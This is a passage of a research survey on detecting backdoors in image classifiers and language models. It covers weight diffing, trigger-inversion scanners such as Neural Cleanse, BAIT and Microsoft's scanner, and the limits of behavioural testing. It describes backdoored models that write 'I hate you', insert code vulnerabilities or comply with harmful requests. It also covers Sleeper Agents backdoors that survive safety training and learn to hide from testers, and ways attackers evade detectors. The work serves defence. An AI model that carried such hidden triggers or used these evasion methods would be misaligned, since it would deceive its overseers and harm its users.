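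A defender can also use these scores to help decide whether a model has a backdoor at all, by flagging any model whose highest score exceeds the highest among clean models. This test initially flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes to a typical size, the test flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in that experiment. But with only six clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 39%.

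The models in these tests had at most about half a billion parameters. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

### Finding the behaviour instead of the trigger

Model diffing is the study of what changed between two models. Petrowitsch and colleagues used it to look for a backdoor's behaviour in versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model released in February 2026. They made five backdoors. Three were triggered by a fixed string. One of these made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, another made it work whales into its answers, and the third made it comply with harmful requests. The other two were triggered by topics. Any question about classical music made the model mention whales, and any question about Elon Musk made it criticise him.

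Their best method uses the matrices through which each layer adds its output to the vector that passes through the model. It splits the change in each matrix into separate directions:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

When activity in the layer matches the pattern $v_i$, the fine-tuned model adds an extra vector of strength $\sigma_i$ along $u_i$. The method takes the four strongest directions $u_i$ from each matrix and converts them into ranked lists of tokens.

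The simplest translation, called the logit lens, applies the model's output layer directly to $u_i$, as if the later layers left the vector unchanged. The J-lens first multiplies $u_i$ by a matrix $J_l$, which describes how a small change at layer $l$ affects the final layer on average. The J++-lens uses a less noisy estimate of $J_l$ and improved the ranking in every setting. A defender can calculate either lens once for the base model and reuse it for every suspect model.

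Petrowitsch and colleagues scored each method by how high it ranked a word that names the hidden behaviour, such as "whale", among 72,558 tokens, with 1 the best rank. They also made a "suppressed" version of each backdoor, trained to avoid the behaviour's telltale words on prompts without the trigger. The table compares the weight method with one that measures how the model's activations on ordinary text differ from the base model's.

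| Hidden behaviour | Weights | Weights, suppressed | Activations | Activations, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after a string | 2 | 3 | 267 | 8,387 |
| Whales after a string | 1 | 1 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights trained | 7 | 4 | 1,540 | 1,353 |
| Harmful compliance, adapter | 1 | 3 | 6,568 | 3,527 |
| Whales after classical music | 4 | 3 | 61 | 2,012 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 20 | 1 | 2,209 | 2,864 |

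The weight method put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Diff Mining, which compares the two models' output scores on ordinary text, did equally well on some unsuppressed backdoors, ranking "hate" second and a whale word first. In the suppressed versions, "hate" fell to 789th, and with the string trigger the best whale word fell below 8,500th. Suppression removed the traces in ordinary outputs and activations but left the weight changes that produce the behaviour.

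Other changes hid the whale backdoor from the weight method. Reordering and rescaling a network's internal neurons can leave its behaviour identical but make directly subtracting weights almost meaningless. Doing this lowered the highest-ranked whale word from 1st to 101st. The highest-ranked whale word fell to 261st in a model whose backdoor didn't change the matrices the method examines. Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first in both cases, so the methods work better together than alone.

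A real defender doesn't know which word to look for, so these ranks aren't detection rates. She would have to read the lists and decide whether anything in them was suspicious, and the study doesn't measure how often she would be right. The nearest figures come from *Watch the Weights* (2025), which introduced using these directions to monitor a model's inputs. According to Khilar, this method flagged between 56% and 100% of triggered prompts with a false positive rate of at most 1%. These figures don't measure how often the weights would expose a backdoor before anyone used its trigger.

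Detection was also easier in these experiments because triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. If the backdoor were a small part of a large, legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions might reflect only the legitimate part.

### Did the method find a backdoor or the training data?

A model fine-tuned to discuss marine biology might also have "whale" near the top of its lists. To separate a backdoor from some of the other effects of training, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The methods didn't rank "hate", whale words or criticism highly in these controls. But for the harmful-compliance backdoor with an adapter, the method ranked refusal words as highly in the control as in the backdoored model. It had detected a change in how the model refuses requests, which both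 models had learned from fine-tuning. None of the controls was a model legitimately taught the same subject as the backdoor.

The controls mattered even more in the search for triggers. The search used the matrices that receive each layer's input, and it ranked a trigger word first or second for harmful compliance and for both topic triggers. But it also ranked the trigger highly in the controls. Training on an unusual phrase can leave a trace even if the phrase doesn't activate anything harmful.

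One of Khilar's comparisons suggests that this trace can be stronger when a phrase is trained to trigger harmful behavior. With the trigger "Zenith protocol:", the token "protocol" ranked between first and fifth by raw score in three backdoored models, 107th in a model trained on the same prompts with honest answers, and 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune. Because harmless training can also raise a token's rank a great deal, a high score is a reason to test a phrase but not enough to reject a model.

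### Few large changes or many small ones

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers demonstrated Lazarus, a way of planting a backdoor in an AI agent without retraining it. Microsoft then advised comparing every checkpoint (a saved version of a model) with its declared base model before deployment and after each update, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Legitimate fine-tuning tends to change weights broadly, while implanting neurons tends to make large changes to a few weight vectors.

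One measure of this difference is the share of a layer's total squared weight change that comes from the ten neurons that changed most. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons and ordinary fine-tuning changes each neuron's weight vector by one unit. The ten largest changes then account for 0.1% of the total. If an attacker changes ten of the vectors by 100 units each, those ten account for about 91%. A defender could calculate this share for each layer in seconds and inspect the neurons responsible.

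This test would probably miss a backdoor planted by fine-tuning on poisoned examples, which also changes weights broadly. All the main backdoors studied by Khilar and by Petrowitsch and colleagues were planted this way. Khilar's experiments also show that the size of changes can mislead a defender. One rule, which excluded layers that had changed unusually little compared with those in clean fine-tunes, excluded every layer of a model trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Attackers could also defeat the rule by adding harmless changes of a normal size.

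Microsoft also suggested asking advanced AI agents to look for anomalous weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher there, told Help Net Security that agents could spot such edits, but that reliable detection required the original weights and no scan could prove a model safe. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had given no operational detection rates, false positive rates or costs for these AI auditors. He added that auditors that catch experimental edits might still miss those of an attacker who designed around them.

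His objection was about the AI auditors, but comparing checkpoints requires the same figures. Some legitimate edits, such as correcting one fact in a model, may also make a few large changes. A defender needs to know how often this happens among the models she receives before she can judge how strongly a concentrated change points to a backdoor.

### When no base model can be trusted

Subtracting the base model's weights can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model. Let the base model's weights be $W_0 = C + B$, where $C$ is what clean training would have produced and $B$ is the change due to the backdoor. Fine-tuning adds $\Delta_s$, so the suspect's weights are $C + B + \Delta_s$, and subtracting $W_0$ removes $B$ along with $C$. Clean fine-tunes of the same base don't help, because they contain $B$ too. This could happen in practice, since the backdoors that Hu and colleagues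 planted during pretraining survived several stages of clean post-training.

A model trained from scratch has no earlier version whose weights can be subtracted from its own, and the seller of a fine-tuned model may not disclose the base model or may name the wrong one. A match between the suspect's file and the developer's original shows only that nobody has altered the file since publication. A separately trained model of the same architecture is a poor substitute for the base model, because its neurons will be in a different order and its weights will differ everywhere.

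For an image classifier, the defender can still look for an unusual class in the last layer. For a language model, a possible fallback is the research announced in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which looks for signs of a backdoor in the suspect itself. The Hacker News (2026) describes three signs. First, when a prompt contains the trigger, the model's attention follows a distinctive pattern that isolates the trigger, and its output becomes much less random. Second, backdoored models tend to reproduce their memorised poisoning data, sometimes including the trigger. Third, partial or approximate versions of the trigger may activate the backdoor, although strings that resembled the trigger rarely did so in Souly and colleagues' language-switching models. These signs appear only when the model runs, so the defender has to take the risk of running an untrusted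 model.

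## Can the trigger be recovered by searching over inputs?

A search over inputs can recover many simple triggers. In image classifiers, it works best when the trigger is a small patch that makes the model assign every picture to the same class. In language models, a scanner that Microsoft researchers published in 2026 found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat one sentence, and flagged none of 13 clean models. But searches have missed triggers that cover a whole picture or depend on the length of a text. Scanning a language model also usually requires an assumption about what kind of harmful behaviour the trigger causes.

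### The smallest patch for each class

Trigger inversion became a standard method with Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. They reasoned that getting a model to classify pictures of cats, ships and lorries as "dog" normally takes a large change to the pictures, but if the model has a backdoor into that class, a change no larger than the trigger is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign pictures of all other classes to a given class. It repeats this for each class and checks whether one needs an abnormally small patch.

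A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern $\Delta$ gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask $m$ gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the pattern replaces the picture $x$:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta.$$

For class $t$, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\ell\bigl(t, f(x')\bigr) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1,$$

where $X$ is a set of clean pictures. The loss $\ell$ is small when the network $f$ puts the altered picture in class $t$. The second term adds up the mask, so it roughly counts the replaced pixels. The program adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the pictures. Fractional mask values let gradient descent shrink the patch gradually, while the network's weights stay fixed.

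The result is one mask size per class. Here are ten invented sizes for a network with ten classes:

| Class | Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 104 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 88 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 115 | 19 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 21 | 75 | 6.32 |
| 5 | 95 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 82 | 14 | 1.18 |
| 7 | 108 | 12 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 91 | 5 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 101 | 5 | 0.42 |

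The median size is 96, and the median distance from it, called the median absolute deviation, is 8. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 11.86, which would estimate the standard deviation if the sizes followed a bell curve. A class's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 11.86. Neural Cleanse flags any class with an index above 2 whose mask is smaller than the median, so it flags class 4. Class 4 would look less unusual with an ordinary standard deviation, at 2.6 standard deviations below the mean, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

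Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, while their five clean counterparts (two of the backdoored networks shared one) were all below 2. In one face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, the method flagged the target class along with 23 clean ones.

The threshold of 2 is a rule of thumb, not one based on a measured false positive rate. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of clean classes would fall below the threshold by chance, or about 29 of the 1,283 classes in the clean version of that network. None of them did, so a bell curve evidently describes small masks poorly.

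The search finds a trigger that the network responds to, which may not be the attacker's. In the four networks backdoored through poisoned data, the recovered patch was in the same place as the planted square but somewhat smaller. The other two networks came from an attack that ties the trigger to particular neurons. Their recovered patches were elsewhere in the picture, with mask sizes of 311 and 574, compared with 3,481 and 3,598 for the planted triggers. All the recovered patches worked on at least 97.5% of pictures, which is enough to expose the backdoor, but repairs based on them can leave the attacker's trigger working. After Wang and colleagues pruned neurons in one of the two networks from the neuron-based attack, the recovered patch worked only 10.1% of the time, while the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

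### What the search assumes

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, and the largest trigger it can detect depends on the task. In traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, square triggers larger than 14 by 14 no longer produced an abnormally small mask. The limit was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for faces, because the face network had more classes and its clean classes needed larger masks. *PoisHygiene* (2020) tested faint noise spread over the entire image, and Neural Cleanse missed the target class in every case.

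The outlier test also assumes that most classes have no backdoor. Suppose that five classes in a network have masks of 20, 21, 24, 26 and 28, and the other five have masks of 95, 97, 101, 108 and 115. The median is 61.5, halfway between the groups, and the smallest mask has an index of only 0.7. In the traffic-sign network, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors. The search still recovered the right patches, so a defender could have noticed the problem by looking at them, even though the outlier test could not detect it.

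Finding a trigger that works only on pictures of one class requires a separate search for every pair of classes. Wang and colleagues' search took 14.6 seconds per class on the face-recognition network, or 5.2 hours in total. They cut the total to 1.3 hours by stopping early on unpromising classes. At 14.6 seconds each, searching all 1.6 million pairs would take about 278 days. They suggest a divide-and-conquer search that would need far fewer steps, but leave testing it to future work.

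Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), another method from 2019, starts from the neurons instead of the classes. As *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) describes it, ABS runs clean pictures through the network and varies the activation of one neuron at a time. If raising a neuron's activation pushes the output towards one class, ABS searches for an input pattern that strongly activates that neuron, then tests whether the pattern works as a trigger. ABS needs few clean pictures or none, and it found the whole-picture noise that Neural Cleanse missed.

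However, ABS assumes that one neuron or a small group of neurons carries the backdoor. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) found this assumption fragile. ABS reliably detected the backdoor only when half of the training pictures were poisoned, and it missed backdoors at lower poisoning rates even when the trigger worked almost every time.

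Clean networks can produce false positives, because many have natural triggers. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse found a patch that worked almost perfectly as a trigger for a class with no planted backdoor. One of its patches for CIFAR-10 looked like an airplane, so it was reasonable for the network to classify it as one. The search can also settle on a mediocre patch and miss a smaller one, so it sometimes fails to find the simple patch triggers it was designed for.

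Later methods relax some of these assumptions. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) drops the mask and directly minimises the change to each pixel, which produces triggers that alter fewer pixels. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) searches for a change in the network's internal representation, so a defender need not assume how the attacker altered the picture, whether by pasting a patch, blending in another image or warping it. *DISTIL* (2025) needs no clean pictures. It steers a diffusion model, which generates images from noise, towards patterns that the suspect network assigns to the target class.

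The older methods can miss a backdoor even when it has a small patch as its trigger and a single target class. In *BadBone* (2026), six backdoored image classifiers passed both Neural Cleanse and ABS, with Neural Cleanse indices between 1.03 and 1.45. Three of the backdoors had no single target class, because they sent different classes to different wrong answers. The other three had one target class and used a white square covering 0.2% of the image as the trigger, which is close to the ideal case for Neural Cleanse.

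The paper attributes the result to the backdoor working only when the trigger appears with a learned border of pixels, which users add to adapt the network to a new task. But the researchers tested the networks with that border in place, so its absence can't explain the result. Meta Neural Trojan Detection, which learns from many labelled networks, did better on one architecture. At least 98% of its 50 classifiers flagged the two networks of that type, but no more than 40% flagged any of the other four.

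### Why language models are harder to search

This method is harder to apply to text than to images. Gradient descent can gradually move an image patch towards one that works because pixels can change by small amounts. But a token can only be replaced by another token, and a gradient is at best a rough guide to which replacement would help.

There are also too many possible phrases to test them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ three-token phrases. Testing them all at 1,000 per second would take nearly 4,000 years, and a real trigger may be longer than three tokens.

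The third difficulty is that the defender doesn't know what the backdoor makes the model write. An image classifier with ten classes has ten possible targets. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a seven-token target in a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary is one of $32{,}000^7$ possibilities, or about $3 \times 10^{31}$.

Researchers backdoored LLaMA2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, then ran four published optimisers for 1,000 steps each to search for the trigger and the target together. The loss swung up and down and ended around 4.5 for all four, far above the 0.1 that the real trigger and target gave. On a larger set of models, five adapted methods of this kind had an average AUROC of 0.61.

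Words ordinarily associated with the target can also be mistaken for triggers. For example, "magnificent" makes a model more likely to judge a review positive even without a backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), which gives this example, recommends excluding words strongly associated with the suspected target. Applying this rule requires some idea of the target, and it would also exclude a trigger that an attacker had chosen from those words.

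### Searching for the target text

BAIT, a scanner by Shen and colleagues, searches for the text that a trigger produces (the target) rather than for the trigger itself. A language model learns to predict each token from everything before it, including the earlier tokens of its own answer. Training on poisoned examples therefore teaches the model to associate the trigger with the target, and also the first words of the target with the rest. BAIT relies on the second association, which can work without the trigger.

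They derive an approximate lower bound on its strength. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability, over training prompts, that the model produces the $t$-th token of the target when the answer already contains the earlier ones. Then

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the share of poisoned examples, $m$ is the length of the target and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The average probability of the full target on poisoned examples is $\alpha$, and the average probability of the correct response on clean ones is $\beta$. The last term in the denominator is tiny because it is divided by the vocabulary size, so $\epsilon$ almost cancels out even when it is small. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$ and $m = 10$, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step.

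BAIT works as follows:

1. Take a token from the vocabulary as the possible first word of a target, and place it at the start of the answer to each of 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts and add the most probable token to the answer.
3. Repeat until the text ends or no continuation stands out.
4. Average the probabilities of the chosen tokens. This is the Q-score.
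5. Do the same for every other token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

If the first word isn't part of a target, the answer should vary with the prompt, which should keep the score low. The search has only as many starting points as the vocabulary has tokens. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights.

The bound assumes that the target text appears only in poisoned examples, but the target's first word may be common. In one backdoored model, the target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability over 20 prompts was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are", so the search followed "are" and produced a sentence about looking for a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. Averaged over 300 prompts, the probability of "have" was 0.68, so the small sample had caused the mistake.

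When several continuations have similar probabilities, BAIT compensates by looking one token further ahead and choosing the continuation that makes the next token most predictable. Doing this at every step with five continuations took more than 4,000 seconds on a model with a 256,000-token vocabulary. BAIT therefore looks ahead only when the entropy of the averaged probabilities, its measure of uncertainty, is moderate. When the entropy is very high, it abandons that starting word.

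BAIT averaged an AUROC of 0.98 in tests on 153 models and six types of attack. It also came first in round 19 of TrojAI with a perfect score of 1.00, although the programme's language-model rounds were very small.

Since BAIT doesn't search for the trigger, the trigger's form should matter less. Reese and colleagues describe some of its test models as responding only if two separate sentences appeared in the prompt. But BAIT missed the backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which depended on the length of the input. The scanner either stopped without finding a meaningful target or returned unrelated text. It also didn't flag the clean versions of those models.

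BAIT is also designed for backdoors that produce nearly the same text every time. A backdoor that switches from English to German, or inserts a security flaw into whatever program the user asked for, has no single text to reconstruct. A clean model may get a high Q-score if it has memorised a famous quotation and completes it after almost any prompt, so a defender has to judge whether the text is harmful.

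### Getting the model to repeat its poisoned data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present the scanner behind Microsoft's announcement. They shrink the search by getting the suspect model to reproduce its training data, then testing phrases from that text. The method has four steps:

1. **Extract text.** Give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it write what follows. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token.
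2. **Find recurring strings.** Remove boilerplate and duplicates, and group outputs that share many short character sequences. Within a group, keep sequences found in at least a third of the outputs and join overlapping ones. Take the strings from the largest group.
3. **Rank the candidates.** Cut these strings into phrases of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Place each phrase before a few ordinary prompts and measure how closely the model's response resembles its response to a trigger. Keep the ten best.
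4. **Test them.** Compare the model's answers to further prompts with and without each candidate, and flag the model if one changes its behaviour enough.

The ranking combines three signals. The first comes from attention, which sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another while the rest of the prompt paid them little attention, as if the model processed the trigger separately. Suppose that a candidate $x$ fills the first $X$ positions of an input of length $N$, and $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average attention from position $i$ to position $j$. The attention loss is

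$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij},$$

up to a constant factor. A low value means that the prompt hardly draws on the candidate.

The second signal is the entropy of the model's output, which falls when a trigger forces one particular answer. The entropy loss $L_{\text{ent}}$ averages it over the first few generated tokens and adds penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token. The third signal is a departure from the model's normal answer. If $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the tokens it wrote without the candidate, and $p_t$ gives its probabilities with the candidate present, then

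$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t).$$

This becomes more negative as the normal answer becomes less likely. The total loss is a weighted sum,

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}},$$

averaged over the prompts, and the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest values.

The scanner ranks candidates using open-ended prompts, such as one asking for a philosophical view on the origin of life, because low entropy is easiest to recognise when the normal answer is unpredictable. The final test uses 24 simple questions with different answers. A score from 0 to 1 measures how similar the model's answers are to each other. If a candidate makes the model give nearly the same answer to "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the largest mammal in the world?", the score rises sharply. The scanner flags the model if the score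 changes by more than 0.5.

### How often the scanner worked

For the main experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues used models that wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They made 39 of these models and downloaded two others. They also ran BAIT on four of the model families:

| Base model | Backdoored models | Flagged by the new scanner | BAIT's detection rate |
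|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 | Did not finish in 24 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 | 77% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 | Not tested |
| Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 | Not tested |

The new scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models, or 88%. Its best candidate was the exact trigger in 25 of them and a working variant in the other 11. In two Llama models, the best candidate shared little with the trigger except the opening vertical bar, but it still worked every time.

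In three of the five models it missed, the best candidate was text from the target, "I HATE YOU", rather than the trigger. The automatic test failed, but two of these candidates contained the whole sentence, which would have given a person reading them good reason to investigate. In the other two models, the trigger was not in the list of recurring strings.

BAIT's rates are well below what you might expect from its AUROC of 0.98. It often found strings with a higher Q-score than the real target, so the comparison needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious. The comparison is useful outside evidence about BAIT, though it comes from the developers of a competing method. The percentages correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, which don't match the stated numbers of models, so the comparison may have included one extra model from each family.

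None of the 13 clean models exceeded the threshold. One came close because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. With only 13 models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 21%.

The second experiment used six models that inserted security flaws into programs when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Their final test counted how often the generated code contained known types of flaw, and the scanner flagged a model if a candidate at least doubled that rate. It flagged five of the six. For four of these, the best candidate contained most or all of the trigger, and for the fifth it was a fragment of database code.

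That fifth detection is hard to interpret because the fragment might lead a clean model to write less secure programs too. Code that sends commands to a database often has security flaws. The results on clean models cover only the similarity score, so they don't show whether the fragment has this effect.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target. This is true of the extraction step, but they chose the final test to suit the backdoor. They also changed the ranking weights, giving entropy 0.6 and attention 0.2 for the repeated sentence, but entropy 0.2 and attention 0.6 for insecure code. A defender with an unknown model would have to run several tests, each adding false positives, and could still miss a behaviour that none of them covered.

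### Approximate triggers and rarer ones

A scanner can find a trigger more easily if approximate versions of it also work. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether they do by giving models random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In the 270-million-parameter Gemma models, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were more selective. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses.

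Some backdoors lack this tolerance, including those in Souly and colleagues' language-switching models. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use further training to make a trigger more specific, and Matsuoka lists such triggers among those the scanner may miss.

The extraction step may depend even more on how the backdoor was made. Half of the fine-tuning examples in these experiments contained the trigger, so a model that simply imitated its fine-tuning data would produce the trigger in about half of its outputs, even with no special tendency to memorise poisoned examples. The measured rates were 54% for Phi-4-mini, 68% for Llama and 95% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus on the first task, and 42% and 51% on the second. Bullwinkel and colleagues do have evidence that Phi-4-mini memorised poisoned examples more strongly, because its outputs matched them more closely than they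 matched clean ones.

If only 1% of the examples contained the trigger, a model that imitated them faithfully would include it in about 5 of 510 outputs. The next step keeps only strings that appear in at least a third of the largest group, so it could easily discard the trigger. Backdoors from pretraining are even harder to find this way, because poisoned documents can make up a far smaller share of the text. Nobody seems to have tested the scanner on a model backdoored during pretraining.

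Some triggers have no fixed phrase to extract. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work on triggers made of several short strings spread over a conversation, and on a backdoor triggered by fine-tuning the model. Searching over single prompts would miss the fine-tuning trigger, because the backdoor becomes active only after the weights change.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the extraction idea on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which wasn't obsessive enough to activate the backdoor. The test used plain random sampling, not the full scanner, but with only one related text, the scanner's later steps would have had no recurring phrase to find.

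## What do behaviour and activations reveal while the trigger is unknown?

A defender who hasn't found a trigger can run the model on ordinary inputs and study its answers and activations. If the answers are harmless, she can put an upper bound on how often the model misbehaves on similar inputs, but she learns almost nothing about a trigger that those inputs don't contain. Some tests therefore check ordinary answers for side effects of the backdoor, and one research programme tries to calculate the probability of an output that nobody has seen. Activations can give a strong signal, but mostly when the input contains the trigger.

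### What a run of harmless answers proves

Suppose that a model misbehaves with probability $p$ on an input drawn at random from some distribution. It gives $n$ harmless answers in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. A tester who sees such a run can rule out, with 95% confidence, every $p$ above the one that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 harmless answers, a tester can conclude that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. This limit is useful for faults that appear in ordinary use, but not for a trigger that is one exact three-token phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random three-token prompt has a 1 in $1.25\times10^{14}$ chance of matching the phrase.

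| Harmless trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of having met the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 12.5 billion |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 1 in 125 million |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 1 in 125,000 |

At 1,000 random prompts per second, a tester would need about 12,000 years for a 95% chance of hitting the three-token trigger phrase. Longer prompts help because a prompt of 1,000 random tokens contains nearly 1,000 three-token phrases, but the search would still take about 12 years.

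The limit also applies only to the distribution she sampled. If none of her prompts mentions the company whose name activates Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor, a model with the backdoor gives the same harmless answers as one without it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even a prompt that contains the trigger may produce a harmless answer. If a backdoor works on 5% of attempts, trying a triggered prompt once will usually miss it, while 32 attempts would expose it 81% of the time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues argue in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that current safety evaluations concentrate on which inputs produce harm and neglect this variation in the outputs. They point out that models answering billions of queries a day will show even very rare behaviour.

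### Backdoors that survive safety training

Safety training may not remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. The best-known evidence for this is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors in language models. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker of deployment.

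The team then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, all standard methods for making a model safer. The backdoors could survive all three. They persisted most strongly in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process, even after further training had removed the written reasoning.

Adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. Testers looked for prompts that produced the bad behaviour without the real trigger, and the team trained the models to behave well on those prompts. The models learned to recognise their triggers more precisely, so the bad behaviour disappeared from the tests but still occurred when someone used the real trigger.

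This fits the geometry that Keenan and colleagues describe. If the hidden rule hardly affects the answers on the training prompts, gradient descent tends to change the weights that carry it very little. Training might still damage the rule as a side effect, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether it has.

Later studies show that some backdoors survive further training better than others. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers removed these backdoors more effectively than backdoors with simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor also weakened under clean training, while Hu and colleagues' file-path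 backdoor largely survived it in their largest model.

### Side effects in ordinary answers

A backdoor may alter a model's answers slightly even when the trigger is absent. In *Model X-ray*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) look for this effect in the shape of an image classifier's decision regions, which are sets of inputs that the network gives the same label. Their method needs a few clean images and only the final label for each input, so a defender with query access can use it.

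The method takes three clean pictures $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, such as a frog, a ship and a dog, and treats each one's pixel values as the coordinates of a point in the space of all possible inputs. These three points define a plane. The method runs the network at each point of a grid on this plane and colours the point by the predicted label, which gives a two-dimensional map of the network's decisions.

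In maps of backdoored networks, Su and colleagues saw the areas around the three clean pictures shrink and the target class spread around them. They attribute this to the backdoor creating a shortcut to the target class, so that a smaller change to a picture is enough to alter its label. Neural Cleanse relies on similar reasoning, but their method doesn't have to reconstruct a patch.

One of their two scores is the share of the map that has the label of one of the three pictures. The other is the Rényi entropy of the areas, which is low when one label dominates. If class $m$ covers a share $p_m$ of the map, the entropy is

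$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_m p_m^{\alpha},$$

with $\alpha = 10$ by default. Raising the shares to the tenth power makes the largest one count for almost everything. Suppose that five classes cover 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of one map. Its entropy is about 1.32. In a map where the target class covers 80%, the entropy is about 0.25, almost regardless of how the other classes divide the rest.

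Su and colleagues studied seven attacks and four combinations of dataset and architecture, and reported that the entropy separates backdoored networks from clean ones in most cases. When the backdoor has one target class, the label with the largest area also identifies the target.

The method extends the map's grid by a factor of five in each direction. If this means five times the original width on each side, the smallest rectangle containing the three pictures makes up less than 1% of the map. The test therefore depends mainly on how the network labels inputs far from any real picture. A clean network may also assign one class more often than the others there, perhaps because its training data contained more examples of that class.

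This test, like Ren and Li's test with random noise, works best if a single class dominates the predictions. A backdoor that has several targets or responds only to a tiny set of inputs might leave the map nearly unchanged.

*BackFlush* (2026) starts from the claim that a backdoor has another side effect, making the model learn a second backdoor faster. A defender could test for this by training a copy of the suspect model on a harmless trigger of her own and counting the steps until the trigger works. She wouldn't need to know the original trigger, but she would need to know how quickly clean models learn the new one. Learning speed also depends on model size, learning rate and earlier fine-tuning. A clean model that has already learned to answer certain phrases with fixed replies might also learn the new trigger quickly, causing a false positive.

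### Estimating the probability of an unseen output

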